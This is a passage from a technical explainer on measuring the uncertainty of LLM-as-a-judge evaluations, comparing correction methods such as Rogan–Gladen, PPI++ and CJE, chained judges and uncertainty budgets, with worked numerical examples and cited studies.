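The corrected accuracy is 60%, with a 95% interval of about ±5.7 points. The raw score of 62% would have an interval of only ±2.1 points, but that interval accounts only for the choice of test questions, not the judge's errors. If the developer repeated the test many times with new questions, the narrower interval would contain the true accuracy of 60% only about 55% of the time.

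About 71% of the variance comes from calibration, so longer tests help little. Even with unlimited test questions, the interval would be ±4.8 points. By the same formula, splitting further labels evenly between good and bad answers is close to ideal for this candidate. For a candidate with 90% accuracy, the best split is about seven good answers to each bad one, because the judge's errors on good answers then contribute most to the uncertainty. Lee and colleagues propose starting with a pilot of about ten answers of each kind and dividing the remaining labels according to the error rates estimated from it.

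Calibration labels can account for most of the uncertainty in a medical result in the same way. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) works through a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. An earlier validation study had put the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its specificity at 96.9%. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. About 80% of the variance of the corrected estimate comes from the specificity, which the validation study measured on 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. A judge that looks for rare failures has the same problem. If 2% of a candidate's answers are harmful and the judge flags 3% of the harmless ones, most of its flags will be false alarms.

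The formula sometimes returns an impossible number. The judge in the example should pass at least 20% of any set of answers, since it wrongly passes that share of bad ones. If it passed only 15% of a new candidate's answers, the corrected accuracy would be −7%. This can happen by chance in a small test, but Edwards and colleagues point out that it can also mean the validation data do not apply to the new sample. Standard software may round the −7% up to zero, which hides this possible problem.

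The usual plus-or-minus interval also needs care with small samples. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* states that Rogan and Gladen's own interval is known to perform poorly because it relies on a normal approximation. Lee and colleagues use a later version that adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each calibration count, and about two of each to the test count. In 10,000 simulations with 1,000 test answers and 200 labels, this interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time at every accuracy they tried. The interval around the raw score almost never did, except at a few accuracy values.

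They also estimated the win rates of six older models on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the human votes for calibration, the intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of random splits. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to distinguish models of similar quality.

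### Using the labels twice

If people had used the example's 400 labels to grade random answers from the candidate directly, the result would have been 60% ± 4.8 points, a narrower interval than the corrected judge's ±5.7. Lee and colleagues calculated that, with unlimited test questions and equal sensitivity and specificity, both must be above about 85% for a corrected judge to give a narrower interval than the same number of human labels at even one level of candidate accuracy. At 90%, the judge's interval is narrower for candidates with accuracies between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

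One reason for this poor showing is that the correction uses labels only to learn about the judge. If the labelled answers come from the candidate, they are also direct evidence of its accuracy. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a general method that Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, uses them for both purposes. It takes the judge's average on the full test and adds the average difference between the human label and the judge's verdict on the labelled answers:

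t = (judge's pass rate on the test) + (mean of human label − judge's verdict)

With 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, each good answer that the judge failed counts as +1 in the second average, and each bad answer that it passed counts as −1. A random sample of 400 answers from the example candidate should contain about 24 such good answers and 32 such bad ones. The average difference is then (24 − 32)/400, or −2 points, which lowers the score from 62% to 60%.

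PPI trusts the judge to the same degree however good it is. A refinement called PPI++ adjusts that. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes it as

t = ȳ + λ(p_test − p_cal)

where ȳ is the candidate's accuracy on the labelled answers, p_test is the judge's pass rate on the test, and p_cal is its pass rate on the labelled answers. If the judge was more generous on the test than on the labelled answers, the labelled sample was probably a little harder, and the formula moves the estimate up. The weight λ is chosen to make the variance as small as possible. A λ of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a λ of 0 ignores the judge.

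The table compares the methods on a candidate with 60% accuracy, 2,000 test answers and 400 further labels. The Rogan–Gladen row uses 200 good and 200 bad answers, and the other rows use 400 random answers from the candidate. The last column uses a weaker judge that is right 60% of the time on good and bad answers alike.

| Method | 95% interval, good judge (points) | 95% interval, poor judge (points) |
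|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.8 | ±4.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±5.7 | ±27 |
| PPI | ±4.2 | ±6.5 |
| PPI++ | ±3.7 | ±4.7 |

With the good judge, PPI++ gives an estimate as precise as about 680 human labels alone would. With the poor judge, it hardly improves on the 400 labels alone, but it doesn't make the estimate less precise.

### Learning what each score is worth

Many judges give scores on a scale, and cutting those scores into pass and fail throws information away. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) presents a method, CJE, that uses the whole scale by estimating what each judge score is worth in units of the reference:

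1. The judge scores every answer, and the reference scores a small random share of them.
2. A program fits a curve from judge score to reference score. The curve can rise or stay flat but can never fall, so a higher judge score never produces a lower estimate. Among all such curves, the program picks the one with the smallest squared error.
3. The curve converts the judge's score for every answer, and the program averages the results.
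4. As in PPI, the program adds the average difference between the reference scores and the curve's predictions on the labelled answers. For each answer it uses a curve fitted without that answer, so that the curve cannot look better than it is.
5. The program refits the curve on 2,000 random resamples of the data. The spread of the results gives an interval that includes the doubt about the curve.

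In another version of step 2, the program first combines the judge's score with the answer's length. If the judge overrates long answers, a long answer and a short one with the same score get different estimates.

The main test used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five candidates. Three were versions of Llama 3.3 70B: one with a standard system prompt, one with the same prompt but a different random seed, and one with an altered prompt. The fourth was the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and the fifth gave deliberately unhelpful answers. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge. The reference was GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much per score. These are the averages over many sample sizes and shares of labelled answers, with CJE using answer length:

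| | Raw judge scores | CJE |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.083 | 0.026 |
| 95% intervals that contain the reference value | 0% | about 95% |
| Pairs of candidates in the right order | 90.9% | 94.4% |

With about 5,000 prompts and GPT-5 scores for only 5% of them, CJE put 99% of pairs in the right order, at a cost of about $4 instead of $55. But the raw judge was already good at ranking these candidates, one of which was bad on purpose. The larger benefit was in the scores themselves, where the typical error fell by more than two thirds. (The first two rows leave out the unhelpful candidate.)

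Because GPT-5 supplied the reference scores, this experiment shows that a cheap model can be calibrated to an expensive one, but it does not link either model to human opinion. Calibrating GPT-5 against people would add a second link with its own errors. A smaller experiment used MBPP, a set of programming tasks, and had a firmer reference because the answers can be checked by running tests. There, CJE cut the error by 32% to 84% for candidates to which the curve applied, when at least a tenth of the answers had labels.

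That condition matters because a curve fitted on one candidate may be wrong for another. *Causal Judge Evaluation* recommends auditing each new candidate with 50 to 200 reference labels. If the average difference between the labels and the curve's predictions is clearly not zero, the developer should fit a new curve or decline to report a score. Three of the four candidates in the audit passed. The unhelpful one failed because its predicted score was 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. The ranking was still right, since even the inflated score was the lowest.

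Passing the audit is weaker evidence than failing it. For the pass-or-fail judge in the running example, 100 labels would estimate the average difference only to within about ±7 points, so the audit could easily miss an error of five points. The audit also checks only the average, so a curve that overrates a candidate's medical answers and underrates its legal ones by the same amount would pass.

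### What each method takes for granted

All these methods carry something over from the labelled answers to the unlabelled ones, and each is reliable only if that thing stays the same:

| Method | What must be the same on labelled and unlabelled answers |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | The judge's sensitivity and specificity |
| PPI and PPI++ | The average difference between human labels and the judge's verdicts |
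| CJE | The average difference between reference scores and the fitted curve |

A random sample of the candidate's own answers satisfies all three, apart from sampling error. The methods can give different results when the labelled answers come from somewhere else. If a developer applied ordinary PPI to the calibration set of 200 good and 200 bad answers, the judge would wrongly fail 20 and wrongly pass 40. The human pass rate would therefore be 5 points below the judge's, and PPI would correct the score to 57% instead of 60%. The Rogan–Gladen formula would still give 60%, because it uses separate error rates for good and bad answers.

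Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations. They kept the candidate's accuracy at 50% and varied the share of good answers in the calibration set from 25% to 75%. Only Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased among the estimators they compared, so it is the natural choice when a developer has an old labelled set with an unusual mix of good and bad answers, provided the judge's error rates haven't changed.

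*Causal Judge Evaluation* compares CJE with Rogan–Gladen on 9,999 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Both methods' intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, but CJE's were ±1.5 points and Rogan–Gladen's ±13.6. The judge had a J of only about 0.4, and Rogan–Gladen had to reduce its scores to two categories. However, when one kind of verdict made up 30% or 70% of the calibration set instead of the natural half, CJE's estimate was off by 14 points and Rogan–Gladen's by less than one.

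A developer sometimes needs a decision more than an estimate, for instance whether a candidate fails on fewer than 25% of prompts. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same error rates to test such claims. It converts the limit on true failures into a limit on reported failures, then tightens that limit to allow for sampling and calibration error. With the judge from the running example, a true failure rate of 25% would produce a reported rate of 10% + 0.70 × 25% = 27.5%. After the allowance, the reported rate can be at most about 24.2% for the developer to certify the candidate with a 5% risk of error. This corresponds to a true failure rate of about 20%. If the developer knew the judge's error rates exactly, a true failure rate of about 23% would be low enough. Feng and colleagues call the loss of power from estimating those error rates the "oracle gap".

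Feng and colleagues' test requires the labelled and judged answers to be random samples from the same source. They say the test is guaranteed to limit the risk of false certification in finite samples, but their theorem allows that risk to exceed 5% by an amount that shrinks as the samples grow, so the guarantee is only approximate with very few labels. In experiments on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, PPI usually correctly certified more candidates than their test did, especially with poor judges. Their test has the advantage of reporting how the judge errs. A developer can use this to choose a better judge, but should do so on labels outside the calibration set, because a judge chosen for results that were partly due to chance will look better than it is on those same labels.

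All of these methods also treat the human label as correct, so the corrected score reproduces any mistake that the annotators share.

### Few labels and weak judges

The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by J, so a weak judge magnifies every error in the calibration. With a J of 0.2, the interval in the earlier comparison grew to ±27 points, more than five times as wide as the interval from human labels alone. At a J of zero the formula fails, because the judge's pass rate is the same whatever the candidate's accuracy. PPI++ avoids this widening by giving a weak judge less weight, but the estimate then comes almost entirely from the human labels, which the developer still has to pay for.

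When labels are scarce, even a decent judge can appear to have implausible error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by estimating the candidate's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, while keeping the error rates within a range. The range is based on the human labels and is wider when there are fewer of them. This makes the estimate steadier but introduces some bias if the true rates lie outside the range. The mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods. A version that groups the answers by the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest with few labels. They are useful but modest, since mean squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, and a 9% reduction is therefore about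 the same as the reduction from 10% more labels.

### Judges that treat candidates differently

Rogan–Gladen is attractive because a developer could measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every new candidate, but this works only if the judge errs at the same rates on all of them. Suppose candidates A and B both have an accuracy of 60%, but B's wrong answers are more persuasive, so the judge's specificity is 0.80 on A's answers and 0.70 on B's. The judge passes 62% of A's answers and 66% of B's. If the developer corrects both scores with A's error rates, A gets 60% and B gets 65.7%, so the correction widens B's false lead from 4 points to 5.7.

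If the judge's error rates are the same for both candidates, the formula subtracts the same number from both pass rates and divides both results by the same J. For any judge better than chance, this always preserves the order of the candidates and widens the gap between them, whether or not the gap is real.

Fiedler found a severe real case in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, whose answer key supplies the true accuracies. The candidates were Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and one of the judges was Mistral Large. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets:

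| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate calibration | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

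In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the raw scores put it well behind Qwen, and the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval far from zero. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so the judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Separate calibration removed the misleadingly precise result but left an interval more than 100 points wide. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it overestimated the lead, and its interval narrowly excluded the true value.

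In the mathematics results, the shared correction showed a clear lead for Qwen over Gemma, although the two models were practically tied. The judge's J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference included zero, so a developer who checked J might have seen no reason to avoid sharing the calibration. Fiedler therefore treats J and the difference in J as warning signs, not as a test that can show a comparison is safe. For close comparisons, he recommends PPI++ with separate labels for each candidate, which gives up much of the saving from reusing a calibration.

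Epidemiologists have long called this problem differential misclassification. Edwards and colleagues advise estimating a test's error rates separately in each group when they may differ. With language models, the groups keep changing. Each new version of a candidate may write differently, and training a candidate on the judge's scores can make an old calibration out of date.

### Biases that look like quality

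Some developers try to remove a known bias without any human labels. If a judge likes long answers, they include length in the statistical model that turns its pairwise choices into a ranking, estimate how much length matters, and subtract it. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that the judge's choices cannot provide this estimate. In the usual model, the probability that the judge prefers answer a to answer b is

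σ(θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b) + κ)

where θ is the quality of an answer, x is its length, c is the judge's taste for length and κ is its preference for whichever answer comes first. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Now add δ·x to the quality of every answer and subtract δ from c. The two changes cancel in the formula, so every probability stays the same, whatever the value of δ. A judge that loves length and a judge that dislikes it can therefore make exactly the same choices, if long answers are mediocre in one case and excellent in the other. More comparisons do not help. In 48 sets of real verdicts, the data contained no information at all about c, even when the researchers collected 26 times as many comparisons. The order preference κ is different: the judge can see the same pair in both orders, which reveals it.

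Software that fits such a model still returns a number for c because it adds a starting assumption, usually that quality and length are unrelated. The "debiased" ranking is right when that assumption is right. In one simulation setting, the correction helped when the correlation between quality and length was below about 0.45 and did harm above that. In other settings, this threshold ranged from 0.22 to 0.60.

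Real data show the same split. In one test, each judge had to find the five best answers in sets of 30, built so that wordiness had nothing to do with quality. For five cheap judges, including GPT-4o-mini, the correction raised the share of the best answers found by 20 to 32 percentage points. It made little difference for most stronger judges, which had already found all five. On SummEval, a set of summaries with human ratings, people also tended to prefer longer summaries, and the correction lowered the share found from 52% to 43%. On Nectar it lowered the share from 58% to 52%, but this is weaker evidence of harm because Nectar's reference rankings come from GPT-4, which ranks detailed answers higher. A correction for length would therefore look bad there even if people would approve of it.

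Human labels can be used to correct a judge for the influence of length and formatting. One study fitted such a correction to the human verdicts in LLMBar, whose adversarial questions pair a good answer with an attractive but worse one. The correction raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with people from 58% to 86% on one adversarial group. Agreement hardly changed on ordinary questions, where length was a fair sign of quality.

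Xu and colleagues suggest two cheaper ways to get the missing information. A developer can collect a few trusted comparisons and apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the raw ranking does. With ten or more trusted comparisons, this rule never applied a harmful correction in 6,000 trials for each number of comparisons, but even with 40 it applied a helpful correction only 59% of the time. The developer can also write a short and a long version of each answer with the same content. Because the two versions are equal in quality, the judge's choice between them reflects only its length bias, plus any order bias. This fails if the longer version explains something better, because the developer will then mistake an improvement for bias.

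Telling the judge to ignore length or citations is simpler still, but it can make the judge miss real differences in quality. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, gave three commercial judges pairs of answers with source labels added to one answer in each pair. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the slightly weaker answer in up to half of cases when it had citations. Strict instructions to disregard citations reduced this to zero, and the judges still recognised at least 93% of clearly correct answers. But they also began to declare ties between answers of moderately different quality, including pairs on which two human annotators had agreed about the better one. A procedure that first removed the citations and then compared the remaining text recovered at least 96.5% of those decisions, but it required a second call to the model. Any such change to the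 prompt alters the judge's error rates, so the developer has to run the judge again on the labelled answers before correcting its scores.

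## Adding up uncertainty when one judge is checked against another

Human labels for every new judge are expensive, so developers often check a cheap judge against a strong one and check only the strong one against people. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) uses a test suite of this kind. Human experts scored 15 of its 54 folders of code, and a model calibrated to those experts scored the other 39. Most of the paper's agreement figures therefore compare a judge with another model. Such a chain has one more link than a chain with a single judge:

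candidate's score → cheap judge → strong judge → human labels

### Error rates over two links

Suppose the strong judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 against human labels, like the judge in the earlier examples. The cheap judge has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.90 against the strong judge, so it passes 90% of the answers the strong judge passes and fails 90% of those the strong judge fails. To compare the cheap judge with people, the developer must assume that its verdict depends on the truth only through the strong judge's verdict. For example, among the answers the strong judge passed, the cheap judge must be as likely to pass a bad one as a good one.

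Under this assumption, the cheap judge passes a good answer either by agreeing with a correct pass or by disagreeing with a wrong fail. It fails a bad answer in the same two ways:

sensitivity = 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.82

specificity = 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.74

Youden's J, the sum of sensitivity and specificity minus 1, follows a simpler rule. It equals the judge's pass rate on good answers minus its pass rate on bad ones. If the strong judge passes a share x of some set of answers, the cheap judge passes 0.10 + 0.80x of them, where 0.80 is the cheap judge's J against the strong judge. For good answers x is 0.90 and for bad ones it is 0.20. The 0.10 cancels in the subtraction, which leaves

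J = 0.80 × (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56

The J of a chain is therefore the product of its links' J values. Three links with a J of 0.80 each give a chain J of 0.51, and six give 0.26.

The correction from pass rate to accuracy divides by J, so the standard error from test sampling is also divided by J, giving √(p(1 − p)/n)/J. For a candidate with 60% accuracy and 2,000 test answers, this error is 1.1 percentage points if people grade the answers, 1.6 with the strong judge and 2.0 with the cheap one. To bring its error down to 1.1 points, the cheap judge would have to grade about three times as many answers, which is usually affordable.

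### When the judges share errors

The two agreement rates do not establish the assumption behind this calculation. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, 600 of them good, the strong judge wrongly passes 80 and wrongly fails 60. The cheap judge reverses 62 of the 620 passes and 38 of the 380 fails. Its real quality depends on which 100 verdicts it reverses:

| Verdicts that the cheap judge reverses | Sensitivity | Specificity | J |
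|---|---|---|---|
| Only wrong ones | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Right and wrong ones at the same rate (the assumption) | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Only right ones | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

A developer who has only the strong judge's verdicts cannot tell these cases apart. This doesn't affect the corrected score on these 1,000 answers, because the cheap judge passes 596 of them in every case. But it can affect the next candidate's score. If that candidate's accuracy is 80% and the cheap judge's error rates stay the same, a correction based on 0.82 and 0.74 would give 93% in the first case and 78% in the last.

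Choosing a judge by its agreement with the strong judge can mean choosing the less accurate one. The strong judge is wrong on 140 of the 1,000 answers, so a perfect judge would agree with it on only 860. The cheap judge agrees with it on 900, more than a perfect judge would, but must repeat at least 40 of the strong judge's errors to do so.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate a new test against an imperfect older one. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which the older test detects only half of all infections and the new one detects 80%. The new test's apparent sensitivity is the true 80% if the two tests miss patients independently, but it rises to 96% if their results have a correlation of 0.4 among infected patients. Independent errors can also make a classifier look worse than it is. In an example from *Challenges in the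 real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, a classifier that finds 80% of positive cases appears to find only 50%, because half of the cases that the reference labels positive are really negative.

Researchers who correct for an imperfect reference usually assume that the two tests' errors are independent once the truth is known. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* describes this assumption as reasonable if, for example, the tests work by different mechanisms. The assumption is hard to defend for two language models trained on much the same text. All the correction methods compared in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* performed poorly when the errors were dependent.

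Model judges share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, using the majority of 100 human labels as the reference. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would have been right 99.99% of the time. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested classifiers as substitutes for language-model judges. On all seven datasets with graded scales, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. This is weaker evidence of shared errors, because noise in the human labels could also produce this pattern.

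A developer can look for shared errors by having people label some of the cases where the judges agree. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same verdict on 91.6% of 3,000 answers. One of the researchers labelled all 252 disagreements and 252 of the agreements. When the two groups are weighted by their share of the 3,000 answers, DeepSeek's verdicts match the researcher's labels 91.4% of the time. The researcher sided with DeepSeek in about three fifths of the disagreements, so both judges must have been wrong in roughly 6% of the cases where they agreed. Labelling only the disagreements would have missed these shared errors, which make up about three fifths of DeepSeek's errors. The labels are one person's opinion, but the design is sound.

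### An uncertainty budget

JCGM defines an uncertainty budget as a statement of a measurement's uncertainty, its components, and how they were calculated and combined. The table for the 100-gram weight is one example. The next table is a budget for the cheap judge's corrected score on 2,000 test answers from a candidate with 60% accuracy. People labelled 200 good and 200 bad answers to calibrate the strong judge. The strong judge then graded 1,000 other answers to calibrate the cheap judge, and passed half of them.

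| Source of doubt | Standard uncertainty (points) | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of test items | 1.74 | 17% |
| Repeated runs of the cheap judge | 0.89 | 4% |
| Cheap judge's error rates, from 1,000 verdicts | 1.74 | 17% |
| Strong judge's error rates, from 400 human labels | 2.43 | 32% |
| Change in the cheap judge's prompt or version | 1.79 | 17% |
| Choice of human raters | 1.50 | 12% |
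| **Combined** | **4.27** | |

Three of the inputs are assumed for this example. The cheap judge changes one verdict in ten when it sees the same answer again. A change of prompt or version typically moves its pass rate by one point, which becomes 1.8 points of accuracy when divided by J. A different human panel would typically move the measured accuracy by 1.5 points. The other figures follow from the sample sizes and error rates.

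The 95% interval is about ±8.4 points, compared with about ±2 for the uncorrected pass rate. As with a single judge, adding more test answers helps little, because even an unlimited number would leave ±7.4 points.

The row for prompt and version covers changes after calibration, such as an update by the model's provider. If the developer uses the same judge with the same prompt in calibration and testing, the measured error rates already include the prompt's effect. A separate row for that effect is then necessary only if the developer wants the result to hold for any reasonable wording of the prompt.

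The square-root rule treats the rows as independent, but JCGM's definition also has terms for covariances, which measure how much errors vary together. For instance, one provider's update could make both judges more lenient. Errors the two judges share are harder to include. They have no row in the table because they bias the combined error rates, and more verdicts from the same judges would not reduce that bias.

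The simplest remedy is to shorten the chain by having the cheap judge grade the 400 human-labelled answers directly, if the developer still has them. Without the last two rows of the table, the interval would be ±8.1 points, compared with ±7.0 for the two-link chain. The extra width is reasonable because direct grading requires no assumption about shared errors. The same answers can also test that assumption. The strong judge wrongly passed about 40 of the 200 bad answers. If the assumption holds, the cheap judge should pass about 90% of those 40, the same rate as for good answers that the strong judge passed.

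### Separating the sources of doubt

To fill in the rows with measured values, an evaluator has to vary each source while holding the others fixed. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) describes a design in which every judge model scores every answer several times under every prompt. The evaluator can then estimate how much of the variation comes from the answers and how much from prompts, models, runs and their combinations. Repeated runs of one judge with one prompt show how reliable that combination is, but not what would happen with another prompt. A prompt that lowers every score by the same amount changes the average but not the ranking, so whether its effect matters depends on the purpose of the test.

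In a simple version, where the effect of a prompt is the same on every item, the variance of an average score is

σ²_item/n + σ²_run/(n·r) + σ²_prompt/k

for n items, r runs on each item and k prompts. More items reduce the first two terms but leave the third unchanged. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same point about the judge, whose contribution to the variance does not shrink as the benchmark grows.

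Extra runs also reduce uncertainty only up to a point. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), 44.7% of the variance in judges' scores came from differences within the same question, and 55.3% from differences between questions. With those proportions, even unlimited runs on the same questions would reduce the standard error by only 26%, while doubling the number of questions would reduce it by 29%. Adding questions is therefore often more effective.

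Regression models can estimate several of these effects together. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, present the UK AI Security Institute's framework for automated graders, which evaluates the candidate and the judge in the same analysis. For marks on a scale from 1 to 10, it assumes that each mark reflects a hidden continuous score:

φ = β₀ + β_grader + β_candidate + β_item + β_grader,candidate + β_grader,item

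The grader term measures how lenient a person or judge is, the candidate term how good the candidate is, and the item term how easy the question is. The last two terms measure whether a grader favours a particular candidate or treats a particular question unusually. An evaluator can add terms for other factors, such as the prompt or the length of an answer. The model also estimates the cutpoints at which φ moves from one mark to the next, so the marks need not be evenly spaced. The fit is Bayesian and gives a range of plausible values for every term.

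With several human graders and several model judges, the framework can treat them as two groups, each with its own average leniency. The estimate for a grader with few marks then draws partly on data from the rest of its group. The framework also estimates the average difference in leniency between people and model judges, but the evaluator still has to decide that the people are the reference.

An example from Dubois and colleagues shows why an agreement rate alone is a poor guide to uncertainty. Human and model graders marked two candidates' answers to four questions, and Krippendorff's alpha was below zero, which indicates severe disagreement. In the regression, the model graders were consistently stricter than the human graders, and there was little sign that any grader treated particular questions differently. Agreement rose substantially once the effect of each grader's overall leniency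 was removed. Calibration can correct a constant shift like this, so the uncertainty budget needs to include only the uncertainty in the size of the shift. Random disagreement would have to be included in full.

Dubois and colleagues simulated the data for all their examples, so the examples show that the method can recover known effects, but not how large those effects are in real judges.

NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), gives the most detailed treatment of uncertainty from the choice of test questions. It separates two measurands that a reported accuracy can refer to. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, while *generalized accuracy* is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The choice of questions adds no uncertainty to benchmark accuracy,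 so dropping that row from the budget above would narrow the interval from ±8.4 to ±7.6 points.

Keller and colleagues analysed 22 models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (multilingual knowledge questions). They used generalised linear mixed models, regressions that treat the questions as random draws from a population and estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty. According to NIST's *New Report*, the usual standard error, the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √n, makes intervals for benchmark accuracy too wide. It is valid for generalized accuracy, but the mixed models gave narrower intervals, though they required more assumptions. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In such cases, a developer could truthfully report that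 one model is better on the benchmark, but not that it is better at that kind of question.

The analysis also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The tested models averaged about 83% on two of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks. On one, about simple tables, they were more consistent on each question but varied more between questions. On the other, about whether logical arguments are valid, the pattern was reversed. Further runs would therefore reduce uncertainty more on the logic task, and further questions would reduce it more on the table task. All three benchmarks have answer keys. For a benchmark without one, an evaluator would also need to include the grader terms from the UK framework and the uncertainty in the human labels.

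### How many human labels a judge can save

The largest row in the budget comes from the human labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how far a better statistical method can reduce the number of labels needed. In their setting, every answer is either right or wrong. The developer has human labels for a random sample of answers, and the judge's pass-or-fail verdicts on those and on many more. The method must be unbiased, meaning that its estimates would average to the true accuracy over many repetitions.

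Their first theorem is that no such method has a lower variance than PPI++ with the best weight. If ρ is the correlation between human labels and the judge's verdicts, the judge can multiply the effective number of labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

A ρ² of 0.5 would thus make 400 labels worth up to 800. Unlimited verdicts from the judge cannot raise this ceiling.

Under the second theorem, ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time but no more often than the candidate's answers. The judge can then at best halve the number of human labels needed.

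An example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a candidate gets 900 of 1,000 questions right. A judge that passed every answer would be 90% accurate but provide no information. A judge with the same accuracy is most useful if it fails all 100 wrong answers and its 100 mistakes are right answers that it also fails. Every pass is then reliable, but only half of the 200 failed answers are wrong, and people still have to find out that proportion by checking. Without the judge, the variance of a single label is 0.09. With the judge's verdicts known, the variance is 0.25 for the fifth of answers that failed and zero for the rest, which averages 0.05. The judge therefore multiplies the value of each label by 0.09/0.05, or 1.8.

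The same calculation for other accuracies gives a ceiling of twice the candidate's accuracy, which approaches 2 only when the candidate is nearly perfect. If the candidate is 60% accurate, a judge that is no more accurate can make 100 labels worth at most 120.

A fixed judge also becomes less useful as candidates improve. The strong judge from the earlier examples is right on 86% of answers from the candidate with 60% accuracy, so the second theorem does not apply, and the judge's ceiling is 2.0. For a candidate with 92% accuracy, the theorem does apply, and the ceiling falls to 1.4. Adding a second link to the chain also lowers the ceiling. For the first candidate, the cheap judge's ceiling is about 1.5 if the chain assumption holds.

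Dorner and colleagues tested the theory on MMLU by using one model's answers in place of the answer key. The ceiling stayed below 2 except when the leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge and expert verdicts as the reference, the ceiling sometimes came close to 2 but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, it stayed below 2 even when the strongest model in the comparison judged the weakest. These ceilings assume unlimited judge verdicts, so the savings in practice would be smaller. The models are old, but the theorems do not depend on them.

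Dorner and colleagues also let the judge express uncertainty by using the probability that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to the candidate's answer instead of the judge's final choice. This raised the savings somewhat, but they remained below a factor of 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5 and for slightly weaker models such as GPT-4. They slightly exceeded 2 for Llama 3 70B, which was five percentage points less accurate than the judge.

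The same work explains why a high agreement rate cannot replace human labels. A judge with 85% agreement can be biased by up to 15 points in either direction, depending on the candidate. Without further evidence, its raw scores can therefore reliably rank only candidates more than 30 points apart. A weak judge can even reverse a ranking. This happens, for example, when each question has two possible answers and the candidates are right wherever the judge is right. Any further right answer is then on a question the judge gets wrong, so the judge marks it wrong and the candidate's score falls.

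The limit does not apply where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or where a developer can train a specialised judge that is more accurate than the candidate. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the candidate, the limit rises to 4. It also does not cover methods that accept a little bias in return for lower variance, such as Shen and colleagues' use of bounded error rates.

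Developers can also choose which answers people label instead of sampling them at random. In the example of the candidate with 90% accuracy, all the uncertainty is in the 200 answers that the judge failed. If people labelled only those, each label would be as informative as nine random ones. But a developer could not know in advance that every pass was correct, and would have to use some labels to check the passes.

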